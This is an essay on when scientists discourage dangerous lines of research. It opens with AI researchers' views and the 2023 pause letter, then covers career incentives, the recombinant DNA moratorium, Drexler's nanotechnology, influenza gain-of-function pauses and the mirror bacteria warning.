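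In the same poll, about 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Since these shares total more than 100 per cent, some respondents must have given both answers. They are the natural audience for a supporter who wants the technology but opposes some ways of developing it.

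Researchers worried about the same technology may still not regard one another as allies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers who worked on the social harms of AI objected that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected the damage companies were already doing.

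*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces this quarrel partly to a factual disagreement about how likely it is that anyone will build an AI that people can't control, and partly to different values. Researchers concerned with uncontrollable AI tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while those concerned with present harms tend to put the worst-off first. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes with many exceptions, and that both groups support many of the same policies. Even so, one camp may treat a warning from the other the way people usually treat criticism from outsiders, although both work on AI.

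All of these are opinions, and a researcher doesn't lose a grant or a co-author by ticking "much slower". None of the figures here shows how many respondents later refused a project. Evidence of what researchers do when something is at stake has to come from their work.

### What publication rewards

The best evidence on which problems scientists choose comes from biomedicine and chemistry. In that research, "risky" means likely to fail, not necessarily dangerous. A speculative theory of physics is risky in this sense but harmless, whereas someone could make a virus more contagious by routine methods.

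Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a map of chemical knowledge from the abstracts of about 6.5 million papers, linking two chemicals whenever a paper mentioned them together. They could then tell whether each later paper repeated an existing link, joined two known chemicals for the first time, or introduced a new chemical, which they called a jump. The table shows how common each kind of link was from 1983 to 2008 and the average number of citations to papers built around it. The last column is explained below.

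| Kind of work | Share of links | Average citations per paper | Chance of success needed, relative to repeat work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | 1 |
| Makes a new link between known chemicals | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 |
| Introduces a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 |

In 1983 there were 22 times as many unexplored links as known ones, and by 2008 there were 188 times as many. Yet scientists' mix of strategies stayed almost the same. Foster and colleagues modelled these choices and found that scientists' preference for familiar links had to grow sharply over the period to explain the stable mix.

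Novel papers earned more citations on average, so the preference needs explaining too. The likely reason is that novel projects fail more often, and a failed project usually produces no paper and no citations. A scientist's expected citations from a project are

p × c

where p is the chance that it succeeds and c is the average number of citations if it does. A jump breaks even with repeat work when its p is 8.38 ÷ 12.90, or 0.65, of the p for repeat work. If a routine project has an 80 per cent chance of success, a jump needs 52 per cent. Foster and colleagues doubt that new ideas work out nearly that often. They can't measure it, however, because their data contain only the projects that succeeded.

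Foster and colleagues think that a scientist who cared only about citations would hardly ever try anything new, and that scientists who do are taking a risk in the hope of fame. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had introduced new chemicals and links more often than other authors. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because the map doesn't record scientists' motives.

Supporters who want to discourage a dangerous line of research would have more influence while it is new than once it is established. A dangerous project that is also speculative is already a poor career choice for most scientists. Suppose a routine project has an 80 per cent chance of success and a speculative one 45 per cent. The routine project is worth about 6.7 expected citations and the speculative one 5.8, so a scientist who chooses the speculative one is probably hoping for recognition, which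 her colleagues can withhold. Once the line was established, the work would bring steady publications as well as admiration, and anyone who left would face the difficulty of switching to another line.

The same pull affects which topics researchers switch to. If a safer topic is untried, switching to it also means accepting a higher chance of failure. Supporters will probably do better if they can point to a safe topic with an established literature, or persuade a funder to bear some of the extra risk of failure.

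Papers record what scientists managed to publish, so they are weak evidence of what scientists believe. A chemist who thinks her work is dangerous but continues for her career looks the same on the map as one who has never considered the risks. The method also counts chemicals that appear in the same paper, even if the scientists didn't study any connection between them. Academic chemistry may also be a poor guide to AI, where companies do much of the research.

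### How habits pass through training

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, treats research groups as an evolving population. Successful laboratories place more of their students in jobs, and those students set up laboratories that work in much the same way. The practices that help laboratories succeed therefore become more common, even if no individual scientist changes how she works.

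Her computer model starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking, again in the sense of likely to fail. Conservative laboratories succeed with 80 per cent of their projects and earn one unit of credit each time. Risk-taking laboratories succeed less often but earn more, from 2 to 20 units depending on the simulation. Each has its own success rate, which is

max(0, cx² − f)

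where x is a random number between 0 and 1, and c and f are constants that determine how favourable the odds are. After each round of projects, the oldest of a few randomly chosen laboratories closes. Then the laboratory with the most credit in another random group produces a successor.

The result depends on whether students inherit their adviser's success rate as well as her taste for risk. With c = 0.4 and f = 0.02, which O'Connor gives as an example, about 22 per cent of risk-taking laboratories will never succeed. If a success is worth 5 units, the average risk-taking laboratory earns 0.58 units a round, less than the 0.8 that a conservative laboratory can expect, but the best earn 1.9. If students inherit their adviser's success rate, the best laboratories can produce many successors and risk-taking can spread. O'Connor finds that this is especially true when competition for jobs is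 fierce, although other philosophers had expected competition to make scientists more cautious.

But brilliance is hard to pass on. If each student of a risk-taker draws a new success rate, she can expect only 0.58 units however good her adviser was, while students from conservative laboratories can still expect 0.8. Under these conditions, training new scientists works against risk-taking.

O'Connor describes this as "how-possibly" modelling. It shows that a field could become more conservative in this way, but she had no data on real laboratories to test whether any field has. She also concedes that her formula for success rates is arbitrary, though she expects similar formulas to give similar results. In the model, nobody switches between the two styles, whereas real students often rebel against their advisers.

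Her reasoning can also apply to caution about danger, though caution is probably easier to teach than brilliance, because an adviser can tell her students not to build a certain organism. A lack of credit threatens the habit. If half the laboratories in a field avoided a dangerous but prestigious method, and therefore placed 10 per cent fewer students than the others in each generation, they would make up about 37 per cent of the field after five generations, even if every student kept her adviser's principles. If hiring committees and funders rewarded their restraint so that they placed 10 per cent more students, they would make up about 62 per cent.

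These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much careful laboratories gain or lose in hiring. But they suggest that a supporter who helps choose new hires could increase caution more over several decades by hiring careful people than by persuading scientists already in the field.

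## Three histories: recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and influenza research

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a first-year doctoral student at Stanford University, gave up the main experiment of her project, which was to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She had described the plan at a summer course, where her instructor, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He urged her adviser, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

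Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to put frog DNA into bacteria. Morrow had seen what happened to Mertz and chose a gene unlikely to alarm anyone. The experiment worked in 1973, before Berg knew about it, and his laboratory lost its claim to have been first. Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the method, and neither Mertz nor Morrow shared in them. Berg's laboratory had lost a great deal by being cautious, and the field reached gene cloning about two years later anyway.

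### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. At a conference in June 1973, biologists who had just heard about Cohen and Boyer's early results voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment.

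One type of experiment gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. They asked the NIH to set up a committee to write safety rules and called for an international meeting early the next year.

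The people asking for restraint had a good deal to lose. Berg studied SV40 and Cohen studied antibiotic resistance, so each was asking colleagues to avoid the kind of experiment he knew best. But the letter was more lenient about joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, which it said scientists should weigh carefully. Three of the signers, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, already had unpublished results from such experiments with fruit-fly DNA. There was a scientific case for treating viruses more strictly, and nothing suggests that the signers made the distinction to spare their own work, though an outsider would have found it hard to check their motives.

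Many scientists disliked the letter, but Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium. Berg and Singer had helped organise the response to the hazard, so they are not neutral, and nobody was inspecting laboratories. However, Yi, who is much more critical of the organisers, describes breaches of the later rules but none of the moratorium.

Physicists tried to keep fission secret in 1939 but failed because of one laboratory, Joliot's in Paris. Time's *Doomsday* compares the two episodes, and their differences probably explain much of why Berg's committee succeeded. Szilard had little standing and wanted a silence with no set end. Berg's committee included several heads of the leading laboratories and James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA. It published its request, so each laboratory could expect the others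 to have seen it. Most importantly, it asked for a delay of only some months, until a conference could decide what to do. A scientist who complied was giving up much less than Joliot would have, and could expect her rivals to wait too.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under precautions matched to the supposed risk of each experiment. They also wanted to keep a few experiments off limits for the time being.

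Some researchers were restricted more than others. Stanley Falkow, who sat on the working group for plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), complained that people who worked with microorganisms faced the strictest prohibitions, and recalled that virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussion. Plasmid biology was then a marginal field, according to Cohen. When insiders decide what to discourage, specialists with less prestige may have to give up more, whatever the actual risks.

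David Baltimore, another signer of the letter, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military use of the new methods. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Signer belonged to a group that thought scientists alone should not decide who would benefit from genetic engineering and who would bear its risks. He proposed to talk about eugenics and who controls the direction of research, and they did not invite him.

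Berg and Singer reply that the choice was deliberate. They say there was too little time, and that it was premature to discuss speculative uses when public safety was the urgent concern. This defence is reasonable as far as eugenics goes. A three-and-a-half-day meeting that tried to settle the future of human heredity might well have ended without any safety rules.

The defence is weaker for commerce, which was already a practical matter. In June 1974, a month before the letter appeared, Cohen had formally described the cloning method to Stanford as an invention. The university applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium. In February 1975, a Stanford official wrote about how it would look to file a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Cohen said that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. When Robert Helling, who had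 co-written one of the cloning papers, asked about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

Yi reports that few people in the field knew about the patent application at the time, and that Berg worried publicity about it might derail the talks on safety. His worry was reasonable, because in the experiments on criticism, much of the insiders' advantage came from people believing they meant well, and a patent might have cast doubt on that. The scientists at Asilomar may have trusted one another partly because they did not know who stood to make money.

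### How the NIH's rules loosened

The NIH issued its first guidelines in mid-1976. They bound only scientists with NIH grants, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded and most companies chose to comply. *The Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield's draft article on how research funders regulate science, points out that Congress never asked the NIH to set these rules. The agency took on the job because it funded so much of the research that it could set conditions.

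The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the agency that funded most recombinant DNA research had an irreconcilable conflict of interest in regulating it. Roy Curtiss, who worked in the field, said people might suspect the scientists writing the rules of protecting their own interests, and he suggested involving civic groups. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the work at local universities and set up its own committee to review experiments.

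Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, some with strong penalties. None became law, though several states and towns passed their own rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, argued for guidelines instead of laws, because scientists would accept them more readily and the agency could revise them quickly. The dates in Johnson's account show that he was right about how quickly the agency could revise them.

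| Date | Change to the guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Milder rules overall, and a standing procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments in a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used |
| November 1980 | Less containment and less paperwork for other experiments |
| July 1981 | Exemption for work with that strain |
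| April 1982 | Rules still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, with advance review of certain experiments |

In December 1978 the government also added 14 members to the NIH's advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson had feared that laypeople would not understand the science, but he came to support the change because it eased the political conflict. The expansion came more than four years after the letter, when the committee's main task was deciding how fast to relax the rules.

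Some of the people who had first asked for restraint later pushed to relax the guidelines. In April 1981 Baltimore and a colleague proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a rival proposal that kept them compulsory. Baltimore may have changed his mind as evidence came in. Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of experiments by 1995 without any documented harm to public health, and they say that most experts now agree with those who saw no danger in 1975.

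The pause in recombinant DNA research is an awkward precedent. Supporters got a whole field to stop for seven months, but the experiments they stopped were apparently much less dangerous than they feared. Had the danger been real, scientists would have had to hold back for decades, even while companies were making money from the technique, and we don't know whether they could have. Berg himself was less certain by 1977. In an interview quoted in Distillations magazine, he said that speaking up had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

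### Where the money and the work went

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research* (1984) lists 546 NIH projects involving genetic manipulation in 1978 and 1,588 in 1982. Spending on them rose from $61 million to $185 million. Consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so spending roughly doubled in real terms. NIH staff found the projects by searching for keywords, which also caught some that did not use recombinant DNA, and the figures begin too late to show whether the moratorium caused a dip in funding. Still, they show that a field can warn the public about its own work and keep its main funder.

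The rules had a clearer effect on how people did the work. By 1977 several groups were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin, and the guidelines required the most secure kind of laboratory for cloning the natural human gene. Boyer, who had founded the company Genentech the year before, did not want to work in such a laboratory, so he hired chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not cover. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy had influenced this change of plan. Genentech's scientists won the race in 1978. Yi thinks the outcome might have been different without Asilomar.

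This is perhaps the best example of steering in the episode. The rules made one method slow and expensive, and an ambitious company found another that avoided the suspected hazard of unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA. Nobody had to persuade Boyer that the first method was wrong, because a good substitute was available and whoever used it first stood to make a fortune.

The race also weakened compliance. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently because he had misunderstood its status. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results until early March, and only later destroyed them. A writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory found that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the young scientists there. The moratorium had depended on a few laboratory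 heads who knew one another, whereas the guidelines depended on everyone doing experiments, including people whose careers depended on finishing first.

Stanford had suggested that it could use its patent to make companies follow the safety rules, as a condition of their licences. Yi finds little evidence that this worked as a control during the insulin race.

### Drexler and the self-replicating machine

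The supporters of molecular nanotechnology tried to discourage work on a machine that nobody knew how to build, whereas Berg's committee had discouraged experiments that laboratories were ready to do. In 1981 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed that molecular machines could manufacture products by placing atoms and molecules precisely. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he promised great wealth and cures for disease from such machines. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves from ordinary materials might multiply until they consumed everything around them, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

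Drexler had as large a stake in the technology as anyone. He had made his name with it, and in 1986 he co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote it and prepare society for it. In 2000 the institute published guidelines for developers, in which it opposed any artificial machine that could replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It favoured designs that could not survive outside a factory, for instance because they needed a fuel or component not found in nature. It did not object to the rest of molecular nanotechnology.

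On paper, this is just what a supporter should do. The guidelines identified one dangerous line of research, included a substitute for it and were issued early. But complying required no sacrifice, because no laboratory was close to building a replicator of any kind. We therefore can't learn from them whether engineers would give up a dangerous machine that they wanted and could make.

In 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was spending about a billion dollars a year by the middle of the decade, but not on the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had in mind. In *A Map of the Nanoworld*, Munshi, Kurian and colleagues distinguish Drexler's "radical" nanotechnology from two less ambitious kinds. Incremental nanotechnology makes familiar products such as paints, cosmetics and computer chips with smaller components. Evolutionary nanotechnology covers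 new materials such as carbon nanotubes. Companies invested mostly in the incremental kind. A September 2000 government workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology dismissed the idea that the radical kind would arrive soon.

The dispute with Drexler became personal. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had campaigned for the federal initiative, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work because their "fingers" would be too thick to handle single atoms and too sticky to let them go. Drexler answered that his designs did not need such fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley wrote that Drexler and those around him had scared children with stories of self-replicating machines.

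It is hard to say how much naming the danger hurt Drexler. Many chemists thought the machines he proposed were impossible, and a funder who agreed with them wouldn't have paid for the work even if he had never mentioned the danger. Drexler also had less standing to lose than Berg, because he was a theorist and writer, and the chemists and physicists who ran laboratories had never depended on him for methods or grants. In the experiments on criticism, people who seemed only loosely attached to a group got little of the advantage that insiders have when they criticize it.

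But the timing suggests that the warning did some harm. Drexler had described the danger in 1986, but the quarrel became most bitter after 2000, when the government was beginning to spend heavily on nanotechnology. In spring 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay that drew on Drexler's fears and called for people to give up the most dangerous technologies. Munshi and colleagues suggest that scientists who warned against hype may have hoped to prevent a public backlash against their funding. If grey goo frightened voters, everyone who used the word nanotechnology might suffer, including people developing better paint. Scientists could protect themselves by saying that Drexler's machines were fantasy and had nothing to do with their field.

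Drexler tried to calm the fears he had raised by pointing out that the easiest and most efficient manufacturing systems would not be able to run out of control. This shifted his emphasis, but the image of runaway machines was already famous. Berg had been able to tell the public which experiments were worrying and which were not, and the useful ones were already producing results. Neither the useful nor the dangerous machines Drexler described existed, so a sceptical funder could drop both.

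The episode may also have drawn attention away from a more immediate hazard. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering warned that very small particles might harm health and the environment. Munshi and colleagues found that researchers in the field had seldom raised safety questions themselves, and that serious work on the toxicity of these materials was lacking.

### A pause by influenza researchers

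Influenza research allows a closer comparison between restraint from inside a field and from outside it, because both were applied to the same line of work. Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, makes a virus or bacterium more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists do it to prepare vaccines and to learn which natural changes to watch for. Critics fear that a laboratory accident, or somebody who copies the work, could start a pandemic.

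In 2011 two groups reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. That December an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details. A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days.

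The influenza researchers had the most to lose, and they were clearly restraining themselves, but they were not trying to turn their field away from the work. In their announcement, they defended its value and said they needed time to explain its benefits and safeguards. They were also under pressure, since an official advisory board had already objected to their papers. The board later dropped its objection, and both papers appeared in 2012.

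The pause lasted about a year. In January 2013 a similar group of researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their safety rules, and said that anyone working in the United States or with American money should wait until the US government had settled its own. Compliance was probably high, because few laboratories could do these experiments and most of the relevant researchers had signed. Complying was also fairly easy, since a researcher who expects to resume in a few months can write up old results and keep her staff.

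The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA asked for a committee and a conference to decide what to do next. In 2012 governments and the World Health Organization held reviews of the influenza research, but the researchers themselves decided when to end their pause. People who still thought the experiments were too dangerous therefore had little reason to regard the matter as closed.

### A pause by their funder

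The next campaign came mostly from scientists outside the subfield. In July 2014 a group that included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch formed the Cambridge Working Group. It asked for a halt to experiments that might create new pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of their risks and benefits, and it wanted researchers to look for safer ways to answer the same questions. The members studied infectious disease, but most had no such experiments of their own to give up. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose founders included many virologists, replied that existing precautions were adequate.

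In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause such work. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had allowed ten of them to resume as exceptions. The rest stayed paused until December 2017, when the government began reviewing each risky project before funding it instead.

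The working group deserves only part of the credit. In the weeks before and after it formed, the public learned that federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1, and that vials of smallpox had turned up in an old storeroom. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories do not make mistakes. Officials might have acted without the campaign, though they would have had less help deciding which experiments to stop.

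The government's pause lasted about three times as long as the researchers' own and applied to people who thought it was foolish. It did not end the research either, and by early 2019 reviewers had approved new influenza projects in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. Like the American stem-cell limits, the pause mainly restricted government funding, and officials could only ask privately funded scientists to cooperate.

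On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. Bloomfield says the order's definition was sweeping and its larger aim was to govern all pathogen research in the country, including work that receives no federal money. The government can do this through the NIH's budget of about $48 billion, since few universities can afford to lose their NIH grants. By July 2025 the agency had suspended dozens of pathogen studies. The pause has no fixed end date and continues until the White House completes a new oversight policy.

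The restraints grew broader as control moved further from the researchers. In 2012 the researchers stopped one kind of experiment on one virus. The government's 2014 restrictions covered three groups of viruses, and the 2025 order covers infectious agents generally. Virologists know which experiments are worrying but have reasons not to say so. People far from the field may be more willing to stop dangerous work, since they lose nothing by it, but they are also more likely to stop harmless work too.

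Bloomfield thinks the administration's attack on scientists' self-government has been deeply damaging, but he also finds that the NIH is poor at enforcing its own rules and at noticing when researchers have too much freedom. He would have lawmakers give oversight to an agency more used to enforcement where mistakes are hard to spot, where scientists' incentives conflict with the public interest, or where an error could be disastrous. Influenza research that could cause a pandemic seems to be such a case. The agency would still need people who understand the experiments, and many of them will have a stake in its decisions.

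The recombinant DNA rules suggest how scientists' advice can still influence policy after their own enthusiasm for restraint fades. Most experiments are now exempt, but Bloomfield notes that scientists still need approval from Washington for a few of the most dangerous, such as those that make a virus resistant to drugs. This resembles one of the concerns in the 1974 letter. The remaining restrictions are compulsory but narrow, so they place little burden on most researchers in the field.

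### Counting technologies that people gave up

These three histories are famous, at least two of them because of the quarrels over them. A larger collection might give a fairer idea of how often restraint works. Maas describes a sample of his roughly 160 candidate cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

Some of his examples are delays that nobody intended. Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In other cases people considered a technology and decided against it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller planned a bomb of ten gigatons, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it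 was never built.

Maas thinks such a list is probably too short, because cancelled projects leave few records. People also tend to explain restraint away. If a state drops a weapon because it is dangerous, later observers may assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

People looking for examples of restraint can also make the opposite error and count technologies that were merely expensive, obsolete or overlooked. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle and that many projects ended because of cost, political infighting or a belief that they would fail. The flying shuttle is an example of slow invention, but its history doesn't show how to discourage a dangerous technology. Several of his cases also combine motives. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, faced both safety fears and high costs, and either might have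 been enough to end them.

Even a perfect list of successes would not give a success rate, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose that 40 of the 160 cases turned out to be deliberate and effective restraint. The success rate would be 50 per cent if people had seriously tried to stop 80 technologies, but 5 per cent if they had tried to stop 800. Failed attempts are at least as hard to find as successes, since a scientist whose colleagues ignored her warning may never have published it.

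The sample also contains little evidence about supporters. Maas mostly attributes the decisions to governments, treaties, budgets and rivalries between institutions. He observes that restraint by a single country has been easier when development is long and uncertain and yields no profitable product along the way, when one institution controls the work, or when the public dislikes it. Recombinant DNA had few of these features once companies became interested. Molecular nanotechnology required long development with no profitable product along the way, which may be why its dangerous machines remain unbuilt, regardless of what the Foresight Institute advised.

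One of his examples, nuclear weapons, does have a count of attempts as well as results. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Historians can count these programmes because building a bomb takes large facilities and many people, and because they have searched hard for them. Even so, the count includes ideas that officials only discussed as well as serious programmes. A comparable count for scientists' own moratoria would have to start with every public call for one, including those that nobody answered.

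## Mirror bacteria: a field that gave up its own goal

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $4 million to four researchers who hoped to build a mirror cell. One of them was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. She was first author of a December 2024 warning in which she and her colleagues asked biologists never to build one. Berg's committee in 1974 and the influenza researchers in 2012 had asked only for a delay and expected to resume their work.

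Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth almost always uses only one. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its main sugars are right-handed. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, but nobody has made a reversed organism. A mirror bacterium, built from reversed molecules, might function normally. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise them largely by the shapes of their molecules, and most antibiotics depend on shape too, so all three might work poorly against it. It would find less food than an ordinary bacterium, but some nutrients have no handedness. It might therefore survive, infect many kinds of animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it.

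Medicine could not do much about this. Chemists could probably make mirror-image antibiotics, but antibiotics work poorly without help from the immune system, and nobody could give them to every wild animal and plant. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the authors had thought of a countermeasure good enough "to save the biosphere".

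### How the worry spread

In 1992, after a team made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Hardly anyone followed this up. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Ornes (2026) describes how little the people planning mirror cells had thought about this danger a generation later. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the NSF, and they settled on mirror bacteria. They hoped to learn how life began and to make drugs that the immune system would ignore. Glass, who was there, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

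Around the same time, the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was compiling research on catastrophic biological risks. Somebody in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the organisation began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt had helped to invent a way of spreading genetic changes through wild populations and then argued for limits on its use. He grew more worried about mirror organisms as he read about them. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake.

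Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find one, and none of them did. He then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and a group that included Adamala. By early 2024 they were asking experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes any antibodies. Glass was persuaded after Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him and went through the arguments. He said he began to feel ill as he realised what twenty years of his own work might lead to.

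The people with mirror-cell projects did not raise the alarm. Adamala has said she is embarrassed that she didn't see the danger first, and a newspaper account quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* traces her team's concerns to questions from biosecurity experts. Szilard is the usual example of a supporter who saw a hazard before anyone else could. The mirror-cell researchers were best placed to see how such a cell might be built, but the danger depended on immunology and ecology, which they didn't study.

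Without them, though, the warning might have ended up like the one in 1992. Outside specialists supplied the question, and a philanthropy paid for someone to pursue it. The mirror-cell researchers could then tell their colleagues that they had looked forward to this research succeeding and had changed their minds, as two of them did in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. Most of the persuasion also took place in private over nearly three years, which the experiments on criticism suggest is the better approach.

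The 38 signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because people who heard the argument and remained unconvinced had no reason to sign, and Ornes doesn't report how many experts the group consulted. A sceptic could add that a funder looking for catastrophic risks was likely to find some. The funder's search explains why somebody looked into mirror life, but not why Adamala and Glass, who had more to lose than anyone else, accepted the argument.

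### What became of the grant

The NSF grant was for work "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Funders in China and Europe were paying for related projects. Tom Ireland writes in *Danger in the mirror* (The Biologist, 2026) that these projects "have been scaled back or abandoned". He does not say whether the American project was scaled back or abandoned, who made the decision, or whether any of the money was returned.

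Grants like this one usually last three to five years, so the researchers had probably spent most of the money before they published the warning. They may have given up a renewal rather than a running project. Returning half of a live grant would be stronger evidence of restraint than not applying for another, but the published accounts don't show which is closer to what happened.

### What funders and governments did

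The scientists published a 299-page technical report with their article. They asked researchers to pause work on mirror life and funders to commit to not supporting it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Members of the group had already briefed the White House, the NSF, the NIH, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, so most of the important funders knew about the danger before the press reported it.

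Some of the scientists then founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that organises discussion of the risk. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and the University of Manchester held another meeting later that year. The fund and an NIH grant supported a third meeting, which drew more than 125 people and is described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The National University of Singapore co-hosted the most recent one on 28 and 29 September 2026.

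The Debrief reports a consensus around the time of the Paris meeting that self-regulation would not be enough. But Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials tend to favour self-regulation at first, and that many think it is too early for anything more. She said they react very differently once they have worked through scenarios of how self-regulation might fail.

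The table shows what the main bodies have done, according to Ornes, Ireland, the United Nations University and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Body | Position | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe | Its own grantees |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Will not fund research towards mirror organisms | Its own grantees |
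| UK Research and Innovation | Lists mirror biology among topics with potential for misuse | Nobody; it is guidance |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommends a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Recommends a global forum to set "red lines" | Nobody |
| US government | Prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Recipients of federal life-science money |

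The UN Scientific Advisory Board published its advice on 9 March 2026. The board considers the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and it wants international guardrails in place well before anyone can make such an organism.

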